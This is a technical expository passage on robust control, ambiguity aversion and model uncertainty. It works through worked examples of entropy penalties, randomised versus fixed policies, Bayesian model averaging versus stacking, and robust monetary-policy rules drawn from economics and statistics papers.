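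Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into macroeconomics. Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, relate it to economists' theories of ambiguity aversion. With their entropy penalty, nature can replace the nominal law $q$ with any other law $p$, and pays $\lambda$ for each unit of relative entropy, $R(p\|q)=\mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/q)]$. If $L$ is the loss, the result is

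$$\max_p\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[L]-\lambda R(p\|q)\big\}=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{L/\lambda}\big].$$

The right-hand side uses only the nominal law, but the exponential gives large losses extra weight. A decision-maker who trusted the model but disliked risk in this way would therefore choose the same rules, as QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* notes. The quadratic penalty is closely related to the entropy penalty. If the nominal disturbance is normal with variance $\sigma^2$ and nature shifts its mean by $w$, the relative entropy is $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so the penalty is $\theta w^2$ with $\theta=\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$.

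### A one-step example

Suppose the deviation starts at $x=1$, there is only one step, and the loss is

$$(x+u+w)^2+u^2-2w^2.$$

The correction $u$ would bring the deviation to $s=1+u$ if there were no disturbance. Nature then maximises $(s+w)^2-2w^2$ by choosing $w=s$, which doubles the deviation. The controller therefore pays $4s^2-2s^2=2s^2$, plus the cost of the correction, and minimises

$$2(1+u)^2+u^2.$$

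The best correction is $-2/3$. A controller that ignored disturbances would minimise $(1+u)^2+u^2$ and choose $-1/2$. The stronger correction gives a loss of 0.56 instead of 0.50 if there is no disturbance, but 0.67 instead of 0.75 under the worst-case disturbance.

Onatski and Stock likewise find that robust interest-rate rules usually, though not always, react more strongly than rules that trust the model. Bayesian treatments, following the economist William Brainard's 1967 work, often favour caution. In the one-step example, the doubt could instead concern the effect of the correction, making the loss $(1+bu)^2+u^2$, where $b$ has mean 1 and variance 1/2. The correction with the lowest average loss would then be only $-0.4$.

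Now suppose the controller draws $u$ from a lottery with mean $\bar u$. If nature does not see the draw, the expected loss for any $w$ is

$$(1+\bar u+w)^2+\bar u^2-2w^2+2\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The lottery therefore costs exactly $2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$ more than choosing its mean. If nature sees the draw and can adapt to it, the extra cost is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$. For example, a fair coin toss between $-1$ and $-1/3$ has the ideal mean of $-2/3$ and a variance of 1/9. The toss costs 0.89 if nature cannot see the result and 1.00 if it can, compared with 0.67 for the fixed correction. Jensen's argument applies again because every correction between the two is available.

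Nature does not need to randomise here either. In the earlier example with loss $(u+w)^2$, it had to randomise between $w=-1$ and $w=1$. Here the penalty $2w^2$ makes nature's payoff concave in $w$, so a single intermediate disturbance is best. The choices $u=-2/3$ and $w=1/3$ therefore form a saddle point.

Some engineers add noise to their controls anyway, for reasons outside the loss. For example, an attacker might take over a plant's sensors and replay old measurements while damaging the plant. The operator can detect this by adding a secret random signal to the controls, because only genuine measurements respond to it. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, shows that this noise leaves the best underlying correction unchanged when the controller minimises an exponentially weighted quadratic loss. In a one-step example, the best correction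 is $-25/49$ of the starting deviation with or without the noise, but noise with variance 0.1 raises the loss from 0.61 to 0.83. The result requires the loss to include the noisy input applied to the plant. If the loss includes only the intended input, the best correction changes too.

Fixed rules also remain optimal when designers replace the penalty with a firm limit on how far the distribution of the disturbances may lie from the nominal one. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) shows that the worst-case distribution keeps the mean of the disturbances at zero and increases their variance, and that the controller's best response is a linear rule.

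### What the penalty means and how to set it

The penalty expresses how much the decision-maker trusts the nominal model. In the one-step example, the best correction for a general price is

$$u=-\frac{\theta}{2\theta-1}.$$

The correction approaches its ordinary value of $-1/2$ as $\theta$ becomes large. As $\theta$ falls to 1, the H-infinity limit, the correction approaches $-1$, which would cancel the whole starting deviation. If $\theta$ is below 1, the worst-case loss is infinite.

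It is hard to judge directly whether a penalty of 2 or 4 is sensible. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) find the worst-case model for each penalty and calculate how often a statistical test would confuse it with the nominal one, given a record as long as the decision-maker's. An error rate near one half means the data can hardly distinguish the two models, while a rate near zero means the decision-maker is guarding against a model that the data would almost certainly have ruled out.

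Suppose the one-step problem has come up many times from the same starting point, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. With a penalty of 2, the worst-case shift in the mean of the noise is 1/3. A likelihood-ratio test between the original and shifted models picks the wrong one about 20 per cent of the time with 25 observations, and 5 per cent of the time with 100. A controller designed to guard only against models that are hard to detect could therefore use a penalty of 4 once there are 100 observations. The worst-case shift would fall to 1/7, the error rate would rise to about 24 per cent, and the correction would weaken from $-0.67$ to $-0.57$.

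The decision-maker must still choose an acceptable error rate for this calibration. Anderson and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker does not use new data to improve the model. They justify this by considering alternative models that would take so long to rule out that someone who discounts the future would accept the doubt as permanent.

### Shapiro and Li's theorem

The one-step example has a fixed solution because it has a saddle point. In *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control*, Shapiro and Li (2024) prove that the same condition determines whether a problem with many stages has a fixed solution.

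At stage $t$, the controller chooses an action $u_t$. At the same time, nature chooses a probability law $P_t$ from an ambiguity set for a random quantity $\xi_t$, such as the next period's demand. The controller pays $f_t(x_t,u_t,\xi_t)$ and the state moves to $F_t(x_t,u_t,\xi_t)$. Both sides know the history, and nature may choose afresh at every stage, which makes the ambiguity set rectangular. When the ambiguity sets do not depend on the history, the lowest cost that fixed rules can guarantee from stage $t$ onwards satisfies

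$$\mathcal V_t(x)=\min_u\max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[f_t(x,u,\xi)+\mathcal V_{t+1}(F_t(x,u,\xi))\big].$$

The theorem assumes that the set of actions and the set of possible values of $\xi_t$ are compact, which for ordinary quantities means closed and bounded, and that costs and transitions are continuous. The ambiguity sets must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted laws is also permitted, and any dependence they have on the history must be continuous. Under these assumptions, the controller has an optimal policy that does not randomise if and only if the min-max problem has a saddle point at every stage, for every state and history.

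The proof compares three costs at each stage. Let $\mathcal V$ be the best guarantee from fixed rules, $V$ the best from randomised rules, and $Q$ the cost if nature had to announce its law first. Fixed rules are special cases of randomised ones, and announcing first cannot help nature, so

$$Q\le V\le\mathcal V.$$

The lotteries over actions and nature's laws both form convex sets, so a general version of the minimax theorem gives $Q=V$. Fixed rules therefore do as well as randomised ones only when $Q=\mathcal V$, which holds exactly when there is a saddle point in fixed actions.

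The condition applies even to states the system may never reach. If such a state has no saddle point, no fixed policy can be optimal everywhere, although this need not affect the cost from the actual starting point.

Shapiro and Li show that convex problems always satisfy the condition. In these problems, the set of actions is convex, the costs are convex in the state and action together, and the next state is a linear function of both plus a constant, where the coefficients and the constant may depend on $\xi_t$. Their example is a shop that orders stock before knowing demand. Each period, the shop pays for the order, a penalty for each unit of unmet demand and a storage cost for each unit left over. The next stock level is the current level plus the order minus demand. If the shop can order any amount up to a limit, a fixed ordering policy is optimal.

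### Batches and fixed charges

Suppose a shop starts a single period with no stock and pays €1 for each unit ordered, €4 for each unit short and €1 for each unit left over. Demand can have any distribution between 0 and 10 units. For any order, the worst demand is either 0 or 10. Ordering 8 units costs €16 in both cases, because the shop either has 8 units left over or falls 2 short. If demand is 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, every order between 0 and 10 costs €16 on average. The order of 8 and this distribution therefore form a saddle point.

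The saddle point disappears if the supplier sells only batches of 10, or if it adds a delivery charge of €10 to every order.

| What the shop can order | Best fixed order | Its worst-case cost | Worst-case cost of the best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount up to 10 | 8 | €16 | €16 |
| Nothing or 10 | 10 | €20 | €16 |
| Any amount up to 10, with a €10 charge per order | 8 | €26 | €24 |

In both altered cases, the shop's best lottery is to order 10 units with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The average order is 8 units, the same as when the shop could choose any amount. With batches, the lottery replaces the intermediate order that the supplier will not sell. With the delivery charge, the shop could order 8 units, but under the lottery it pays the charge only 80 per cent of the time.

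Ordering in batches satisfies all the assumptions of Shapiro and Li's theorem, since a set of two possible orders is compact, but there is no saddle point. The delivery charge violates the continuity assumption because the cost jumps as soon as the order exceeds zero. Treating the action as a pair of decisions, whether to order and how much, makes the cost continuous, but the set of actions is then no longer convex, and again there is no saddle point.

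The lottery works only if demand cannot respond to the order. With batches, a nature that saw the order first would make the lottery cost $0.8\times20+0.2\times40=€24$, which is worse than always ordering 10. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, build this distinction into the equation for the controller's best guaranteed reward. Let $r$ be the current reward, $\alpha$ the discount factor and $x'$ the next state. If nature sees the current action $a$, the equation is

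$$v(x)=\max_a\Big\{r(x,a)+\alpha\min_P\mathbb{E}_P[v(x')]\Big\}.$$

Randomising then gains nothing, as with an urn filled after the coin toss. If nature does not see the action, the controller chooses a distribution $\phi$ of actions and faces one law for all of them:

$$v(x)=\max_\phi\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi,P}\big[r(x,a)+\alpha v(x')\big].$$

Here the controller may need to randomise. Wang and colleagues suggest the first equation for investors whose trades might move the market, and the second for a workshop that chooses how fast to work, because the arrival of the next job does not depend on that choice. Using the first equation for the workshop would make its policy too cautious.

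### A coin that nature can distort

With an entropy penalty, nature changes the probabilities of events. It therefore matters whether those events include the coin toss.

Take two states that are equally likely under the nominal model. One action has a loss of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other has these losses reversed. With $\lambda=1$, either action costs

$$\log\big(\tfrac12e^1+\tfrac12e^0\big)\approx0.62.$$

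Nature raises the probability of the bad state from 0.50 to 0.73, and the entropy charge takes back part of what it gains.

If the decision-maker tosses a fair coin whose odds nature cannot change, the expected loss is 0.5 in each state. Changing the states' probabilities no longer raises the expected loss, so the robust criterion for the coin equals $\log e^{0.5}=0.50$.

If nature can distort the coin as well, there are four possible combinations of coin and state. The loss is 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so the cost is again

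$$\log\big(\tfrac12e^1+\tfrac12e^0\big)\approx0.62.$$

Nature can do this without biasing the coin, just by correlating it with the state, because the hedge relied on the two being independent. In the worst-case law, heads and tails are equally likely and so are the two states, but the coin picks the wrong action 73 per cent of the time.

With a single nominal model, no lottery can beat the best fixed action if nature can distort it. A lottery that picks action $i$ with probability $x_i$ costs

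$$\lambda\log\sum_i x_i\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{L_i/\lambda}\big]\ \ge\ \min_i\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{L_i/\lambda}\big],$$

since an average cannot be lower than its smallest term.

The protected coin's advantage over a fixed action depends on the penalty $\lambda$. The coin's loss is 0.50 at both $\lambda=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$. A fixed action's loss is 0.51 at $\lambda=10$, where the coin has almost no advantage, and rises to 0.93 at $\lambda=0.1$.

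The choice between the two calculations depends on the randomising device and the problem. A hardware random-number generator has nothing to do with next month's demand, so allowing for a link between them seems far-fetched. A link is more plausible when an opponent could predict the random numbers, or when the randomness comes from some natural variation that might share a cause with the outcome.

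### Several models with a protective belt

The entropy penalty in the last example measures distance from a single nominal model. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues instead penalise distance from a set $Q$ of models. They call the additional probability laws outside $Q$ a "protective belt". A lower $\lambda$ means a greater fear that every model in $Q$ is wrong.

The two-state example shows how a coin affects each kind of doubt. Suppose the models in $Q$ give the first state any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the coin is fair and independent in all of them, and $\lambda$ is still 1.

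| Choice | One model, probability 0.5 | Models from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Fair coin that nature can distort | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Fair coin that nature cannot distort | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The wider set of models raises the loss from a fixed action from 0.62 to 0.71. Even a coin that nature can distort removes this increase, because it picks the wrong action half the time under every model in $Q$. Only a coin that nature cannot distort also removes the loss due to the belt. Randomising can therefore help against ambiguity about the listed models even when it does not protect against all of them being wrong.

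Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use Anscombe and Aumann's framework, in which the coin is tossed after the state is determined. Nature can distort the probabilities of the states but not those of the coin, so their criterion gives the figures in the last row of the table. Their axioms do not settle whether a real coin should be treated this way.

### Estimates and treatment rules

Adusumilli applies the protective belt to statistical decisions and finds that, in large samples, the best estimates and treatment rules are the ones a statistician would use if the model were correct, no matter how much the statistician doubts the model.

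The statistician starts with a model of how the data depend on an unknown quantity $\vartheta$, such as a drug's effect, and allows every prior over $\vartheta$. The belt then allows the data to depend on $\vartheta$ in other ways, at an entropy price. The best rule $\delta$ solves

$$\min_\delta\max_\pi\int\mathbb{E}_\vartheta\big[e^{\ell(\vartheta,\delta)/\lambda}\big]\,d\pi(\vartheta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\pi$ is the prior. Ambiguity about $\vartheta$ thus leads to a search for the least favourable prior, while misspecification only changes the loss to its exponential.

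If overestimating is as bad as underestimating by the same amount, the exponential keeps that symmetry, so the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value of $\vartheta$ that makes the data most probable under the posited model) remains optimal. For deciding whether to approve a drug, the best rule is to approve it whenever the estimated effect is positive.

The least favourable prior for this choice puts equal weight on two effects of equal size and opposite sign. If $\Delta$ is that size in standard errors of the estimate, following the estimate leads to the wrong decision with probability $\Phi(-\Delta)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Nature chooses $\Delta$ to maximise

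$$\big(e^{\Delta/\lambda}-1\big)\Phi(-\Delta).$$

The worst $\Delta$ is about 0.75 with no fear of misspecification and about 1.03 with $\lambda=1$. The statistician follows the sign of the estimate in both cases, because the two possible effects remain symmetrical.

The result does not extend to losses that penalise errors in one direction more than the other. The best estimate is then deliberately biased, and the fear of misspecification can change the size of the bias. Adusumilli also accepts that someone who thinks the model is more likely to be wrong in some directions than others might choose a different rule.

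These optimal rules do not randomise, partly because Alice can only approve or reject the drug and has no protected coin, meaning one that nature cannot distort. Suppose her estimate is exactly zero, the true effect is equally likely to be 1 or $-1$, and $\lambda=1$. Approving and rejecting then have losses of (0, 1) and (1, 0), as in the two-state example. A protected coin would lower the penalised worst-case loss from 0.62 to 0.50. It would also help when her estimate is sufficiently close to zero, so the strict threshold would no longer be optimal.

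Alice would also have reason to randomise if she described her doubts differently. Suppose she knows that the drug's effect in Pennsylvania is 1 and assumes that the national effect differs from it by at most 3. The national effect then lies between $-2$ and 4. Approving the drug risks a regret of up to 2 and rejecting it risks a regret of up to 4, while approving it with probability 2/3 limits expected regret to 4/3. Adusumilli's rule would approve it without randomising.

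Adusumilli objects that such a bound has no axiomatic basis and is hard to choose. A difference of 3 may also matter much more for some drugs than for others, and the bound does not account for this. But a regulator may well know more about how patients differ between states than about relative entropy, and the bound lets her use that knowledge.

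## Averaging over models compared with randomising over them

A regulator who has some idea which models are more plausible can also use that knowledge directly, by giving each model a weight. The standard way to do this is Bayesian model averaging, which Brock, Durlauf and West (2004), in *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation*, recommend for economic policy. The decision-maker starts with a prior weight $\mu(m)$ on each model $m$. After seeing data $d$, the weight becomes

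$$\mu(m\mid d)=\frac{\mu(d\mid m)\,\mu(m)}{\sum_k\mu(d\mid k)\,\mu(k)},$$

where $\mu(d\mid m)$ is the probability of the data under model $m$. The value of action $a$ is then its expected payoff under each model, averaged with these weights:

$$\bar u(a)=\sum_m\mu(m\mid d)\,\mathbb{E}_m[u(a)\mid d].$$

The decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected value, averaged over the models. Because this average is itself an expected value under a single set of weights, no lottery over actions can do better. The rule gives one action for each possible set of data, except where actions tie.

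The more common practice is to select the model that fits best and ignore the others, which amounts to giving that model a weight of 1. That weight can be far too high. When Brock and colleagues compared 64 variants of a model of the American economy, the most likely variant had a posterior weight of only 0.30.

Averaging protects against a wrong model by favouring actions that do tolerably well under several models. An action that is excellent under the most likely model but disastrous under another can score lower on average than one that does tolerably well under both. This protection depends on such an action being available.

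### Two models and a compromise

Suppose action a yields 10 under model A and nothing under model B, while action b yields the reverse. Given the data, model A has a weight of 0.6.

| Choice | Model A | Model B | Average, weight 0.6 on A | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Action b | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Action a with probability 0.6, otherwise b | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 4 |
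| Fair coin between a and b | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Action c, if available | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Without action c, a decision-maker who averages chooses a and gets nothing if model B is true. Tossing a fair coin would lower the average by 1 and raise the guaranteed payoff from 0 to 5. If the weight on model A were 0.51, the coin would lower the average by only 0.1 and raise the guaranteed payoff by the same amount as before. The decision-maker would still choose a, and would switch entirely to b if the weight fell to 0.49.

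Choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one may look like a sensible compromise, but action a has a higher average and the fair coin has a higher guarantee. (Thompson sampling, a method for repeated decisions, uses these odds because trying different actions yields information.)

A worst-case decision-maker gains nothing from tossing the coin when action c is available. With equal weights on the two models, a and b each average 5 and c averages 5.5, so no lottery over the three can guarantee more than the 5.5 that c guarantees by itself. Someone who averages over the models still prefers a with a weight of 0.6 on model A, but would choose c with any weight between 0.45 and 0.55.

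### Weights that justify a lottery

By the minimax theorem, the lottery with the best worst-case value also maximises expected value under the least favourable prior. When only a and b are available, that lottery is the fair coin toss, and the prior gives the two models equal weight. These weights come from the payoffs rather than the data.

Those weights don't determine the coin's odds, since a, b and every lottery between them average 5. The odds can be quite different from the weights. Suppose instead that a yields 10 under model A and 4 under model B, while b yields 0 and 10. The least favourable prior gives model A a weight of 0.375, but the best lottery chooses a, the better action under that model, with probability 0.625. That lottery guarantees an expected 6.25, while using the weights as odds would guarantee only 3.75.

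Without lotteries, there may be no weights on the models that justify the worst-case choice. Suppose that c in the original table pays only 4.5 under both models. It still has the best worst-case value of any fixed choice, but someone averaging over the models would never choose it, because either a or b averages at least 5 whatever the weights.

A decision-maker may also have weights for some questions but not for others. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) studies this case using a policy-maker who has run an experiment in one population and must choose a treatment for another. Before the experiment, the policy-maker gave equal weight to two possible treatment effects in the first population, equal in size and opposite in sign. The effect in the second population can differ from the effect in the first by up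 to a known amount, and the policy-maker has no weights for the size of the difference.

Alice, the drug regulator, fits this description if she thinks the effect in Pennsylvania is either 1 or −1 and that the national effect differs from it by at most 3. Suppose the trial leaves her 90 per cent sure that the effect in Pennsylvania is 1. Her expected regret could then be as high as 2.2 if she approves the drug and 3.8 if she rejects it. Approving it with probability 2/3 limits her expected regret to 1.47, which is lower than the limit for any other probability.

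The same odds remain best however strong the trial's evidence for a positive effect in Pennsylvania, because the trial provides no information about the difference between the state and the country. If Alice also had a single prior over that difference, she would have no reason to randomise. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues conclude that waiting until the data are in does not by itself justify excluding randomised rules, so a policy-maker who wants to exclude them needs another reason, such as convenience.

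### When every model on the list is wrong

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed models is true. If none is, the weights usually settle, as data accumulate, on the model closest to the truth in relative entropy. That model also has the best average logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened).

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain this by writing the Bayesian posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. With $n$ observations $x_i$ and prior $\Pi$, the posterior is the weighting $Q$ of models $\theta$ that minimises

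$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int\log p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac1n R(Q\|\Pi),$$

where $R$ is relative entropy. The second term keeps the weights near the prior, but it fades as $n$ grows. The first term averages the scores that the models earn separately, and the best way to improve an average is to put all the weight on the best scorer. An expected-value maximiser has no use for a coin for the same reason.

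The model with the best score can be a bad basis for a decision. Suppose a farmer can cover a crop each night for €2, and a frost on an uncovered crop costs €10. Covering the crop is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 0.2. The chance is 0.1 under model A and 0.7 under model B, and the true chance is 0.3 every night.

With equal weights, the farmer expects frost with probability 0.4 and covers the crop. If frost then comes on 30 of the first 100 nights, the odds in favour of model A rise to about 110 million to one. This evidence leads the farmer to stop covering the crop, which raises the average loss from €2 to €3 a night.

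A farmer who looked at the worst case over the two models would have kept covering the crop, because covering it costs €2 under both models, while leaving it uncovered costs €7 under model B. In one-off choices like this, a guarantee that holds for each model on a list also holds for every mixture of them, including a frost rate of 0.3, which is a mixture of 0.1 and 0.7. In other problems, the guarantee could fail if the truth is not a mixture of the listed models.

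### When the posterior misses even the closest model

A posterior over wrong models can fail to find the closest one, although statisticians often assume it will. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found this failure in a simple regression problem in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they drew $x$ uniformly from −1 to 1 and set $y$ to random noise around zero. On tails, they set both to exactly zero.

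They then averaged over models in which $y$ is a polynomial in $x$ of degree 0 to 50, plus noise with the same variance everywhere. The models were wrong only about the noise, because half the points had none. The flat line $y=0$ was the closest model to the truth in relative entropy and gave the best predictions by squared error. It belonged to the simplest class of models, which had substantial prior weight. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree, and its predictions were poor.

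The points at zero cause the problem, even though they lie exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the models without these points, ordinary Bayesian averaging worked well. With the points included, a mixture of complicated curves can have a better logarithmic score than any single model on the list, even though it predicts $y$ badly by squared error.

Their remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability of the data to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

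$$\mu_\eta(m\mid d)\ \propto\ \mu(d\mid m)^{\eta}\,\mu(m).$$

With $\eta=1$ this is ordinary updating, and with $\eta=0$ the weights never change. Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses the rate from the data. In an example with 100 points it picked about 0.4 and predicted well. In their experiments, Bayesian methods of choosing $\eta$ worked much less well, and several standard methods of model selection also had serious problems. They caution that further study is needed to establish whether real data produce the same failure.

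Slower learning would not save the farmer's crop, because any fixed positive rate only delays the point at which one model has nearly all the weight. With $\eta=0.4$, the odds in favour of model A are still about 1,650 to one after 100 nights.

### Weighting models by how well they predict together

Another approach is to give up the idea that the weights are probabilities of being true. Stacking chooses the weights $w_k$ so that the combined prediction does well when the models predict each observation $y_i$ from all the others, $y_{-i}$:

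$$\max_w\ \sum_i\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i\mid y_{-i}).$$

The sum over models is now inside the logarithm, so the score applies to the models' combined prediction. For the farmer, the best weights after 30 frosts in 100 nights are 2/3 on model A and 1/3 on model B. The combined prediction is a frost rate of 0.3, and the farmer covers the crop.

These weights are for averaging the two models' predictions, not for picking a model at random. Acting on the averaged prediction costs the farmer €2 a night. If the farmer instead drew one model each night with these probabilities and acted on its prediction, the crop would be left uncovered two nights in three, and the average cost would be €2.67 a night.

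*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends stacking for a method in which a language model writes the candidate models, because there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them. Statisticians call such problems *M-open*. *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026), which estimates the chances of joint extreme events, also calculates weights by pseudo-BMA. This method uses the same leave-one-out predictions as stacking but scores each model separately, so it would still put nearly all the farmer's weight on model A.

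The best weights may also change over time. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) recalculates them each period. In one test with nine candidate models, none of them the true one, the predictions varied more than when the true model was included, but the results were broadly comparable.

McLatchie and colleagues make the same change to the Bayesian posterior as stacking makes to the weights on a short list. Their predictively oriented posterior minimises

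$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\int p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac1n R(Q\|\Pi).$$

If one of the models is true, the weights concentrate on it as usual. Otherwise they generally stay spread out, roughly in proportion to the share of the data that each model describes best. The user can tell from this spread that no single model can account for the data, which they couldn't tell from an ordinary posterior because it becomes ever more certain.

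The predictively oriented posterior is awkward to compute and has no simple update when a new observation arrives. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation that works with a much wider range of standard sampling methods. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) keeps the ordinary posterior unless a check detects misspecification, in which case the user can switch to the predictively oriented one.

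All these methods change only the weights, so a user who then maximises expected payoff still chooses a fixed action. The methods also combine only the models on the list. If frost came on 90 per cent of nights, the farmer could do no better than to put all the weight on model B.

### Central banks with competing models

Economists have compared averaging with worst-case rules most directly in studies of interest rates. In *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, Levin and Williams (2003) use three models of the American economy. In the first, people look only to the future when they set prices and spend. In the second, inflation and output depend only on their past values and past interest rates. The third combines the two and adds habits in household spending.

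The central bank sets its interest rate using last period's rate, inflation and the output gap, with one coefficient for each. Its loss is a weighted sum of the variances of inflation, the output gap and changes in the interest rate. In the figures below, inflation and the output gap have equal weight, and changes in the interest rate have half that weight.

| How the coefficients are chosen | Forward-looking model | Backward-looking model | Habit model | Average loss | Worst loss |
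|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for forward-looking model | 10.0 | unstable | 28.8 | – | – |
| Best for backward-looking model | 14.4 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 17.2 | 25.8 |
| Best for habit model | 12.0 | 77.3 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 77.3 |
| Lowest average loss, equal weights | 12.1 | 12.7 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 22.5 |
| Lowest worst-case loss | 12.3 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 18.4 | 21.5 |

A rule designed for one model can be disastrous in another, but the equal-weight rule does fairly well in all three. The worst-case rule lowers the largest loss by about 4 per cent relative to the equal-weight rule, but raises the average loss by 17 per cent. Most of that increase comes from the backward-looking model, where the loss rises from 12.7 to 21.5.

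The worst-case rule does this because losses in the habit model are high whatever the bank does. Even the best policy of any form loses 19.5 there, compared with 11.3 in the backward-looking model and 9.6 in the forward-looking one. Regret allows for these differences by comparing a rule's loss in each model with that of the best policy for that model. The largest regret is 3.0 for the equal-weight rule and 10.2 for the worst-case rule.

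The equal-weight rule works so well because, in each model, the loss rises only slowly as the coefficients move away from their best values, so a range of coefficients gives acceptable results in all three. This range disappears if the bank cares about inflation but not output. The best rule then barely reacts to the output gap in the two models with forward-looking behaviour, but reacts strongly in the backward-looking one. With the same weight on interest-rate changes, the average loss under the equal-weight rule is 61 per cent above what the bank could achieve if it knew the true model, compared with 17 per cent when it also cares about output.

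In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2008) repeat the comparison with four models developed at the European Central Bank. Moving from equal weights to the worst-case rule lowers the largest loss by 7 per cent and raises the average loss by 6 to 17 per cent, depending on how much the bank cares about output. They consider this increase moderate for the protection it gives, but they object to the worst-case rule on other grounds.

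One objection to the worst-case rule is that only a strange set of beliefs would justify it. Kuester and Wieland calculate the weights that would lead someone averaging over the models to choose the same coefficients, and find that between 96 and 100 per cent of the weight falls on a single model, in which inflation is especially volatile. Their calculation checks only that small changes to the coefficients would not lower the weighted loss. A very different rule might still do better with those weights because, like action c, the worst-case choice among fixed rules may not be the best choice for any set of weights.

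The worst-case rule is also fragile. If the bank reacts slightly more strongly to its own past interest rate, losses in one of the other models rise steeply. The rule also does not change with new evidence. The models started with equal weights in 1999. By the end of 2005, based on the data since then, one model had a probability of about 70 per cent and the model behind the worst-case rule had only about 10 per cent.

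Kuester and Wieland suggest a compromise, which Brock and colleagues also discuss. The bank minimises

$$(1-e)\sum_m p_mL_m+e\max_m L_m,$$

where $L_m$ is the loss in model $m$, $p_m$ is its weight and $e$ sets the importance of the worst case. With equal weights and $e=0.5$, the resulting rule is considerably less fragile than the pure worst-case rule. New data can also change it through the weights.

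The best choice under a compromise of this kind can depend on whether randomising is allowed. In the table with actions a and b, a decision-maker who cannot randomise would pick a for every $e$ below 1, since both actions have a worst-case value of zero and a has the higher average. If lotteries are allowed, a fair coin toss between a and b is best once $e$ exceeds 1/6.

Brock and colleagues weight the models using American data for 1970 to 2002. They compare the Taylor rule, which reacts only to inflation and the output gap, with an optimised rule, which also uses last period's interest rate and has the best coefficients for the most likely model. In the 64 backward-looking models, the Taylor rule has an average loss of 22.0. In those where the optimised rule keeps the economy stable, its loss is 45 per cent lower on average. In another 64 models, with partly forward-looking expectations,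 the Taylor rule's average loss is 23.6 and the optimised rule's loss is 68 per cent lower on average.

However, the optimised rule makes the economy unstable in four of the backward-looking models. Together they have a posterior probability of 0.003, but instability means an infinite loss. Both strict averaging and the worst-case criterion would therefore reject the rule. Brock and colleagues calculate how bad instability would have to be for the two rules to come out equal if its loss were finite. According to their table, the loss would have to be 135 times that of the Taylor rule. (Their text gives a figure of about 65, but the probabilities support the table.)

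They also suggest applying the worst-case criterion only to models that the data make reasonably likely, such as those at least one-twentieth as likely as the best model. Eight backward-looking models pass this test. Among them, the optimised rule's largest loss is 13.1 and the Taylor rule's is 23.2, so the optimised rule is now better both on average and in the worst case. This result holds only if the cut-off is high enough to exclude the four unstable models.

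*Designing Robust Monetary Policy Using Prediction Pools* (Deák, Levine and colleagues, 2019) combines three models of the American economy without assuming that any of them is true. Two of the models include different kinds of friction in financial markets. The models are weighted to give their combined forecasts the best record. The resulting policy changes interest rates more gradually than one based on Bayesian model averaging, but reacts more strongly to inflation and output growth. The weights are also less sensitive to unusual observations and less likely to give one model all the influence. Deák and colleagues call it "a counsel of despair" to plan for the worst case when central banks have spent so much effort testing their models.

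None of the four studies considered randomised rules. Brock and colleagues explicitly assume that policy is deterministic, and the others search for the best coefficients of a single rule. Their figures still show how little a lottery over such rules could have improved the worst case. In the table from Levin and Williams, no choice of the three coefficients brings the loss in the habit model below 21.4. A bank that drew its coefficients at random and then announced them would therefore lose at least 21.4 on average in that model, but the fixed worst-case rule already limits the loss to 21.5. In Kuester and Wieland's study, the worst-case rule performs practically as well in its least favourable model as the best rule of its kind for that model, so a lottery would have gained almost nothing.

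## Deciding when to stop without knowing how long a need will last

Lotteries barely helped the central banks, but they can help a great deal in deciding when to take a single irreversible step. The standard example is the rent-or-buy problem, also called ski rental. A skier who does not know how many days she will ski can rent skis for €1 a day or buy them for €$B$, where $B$ is a whole number above 1. Managing a phone's power involves a similar choice. Keeping an idle component on uses energy all the time, while putting it to sleep means using a one-off amount of energy to wake it again.

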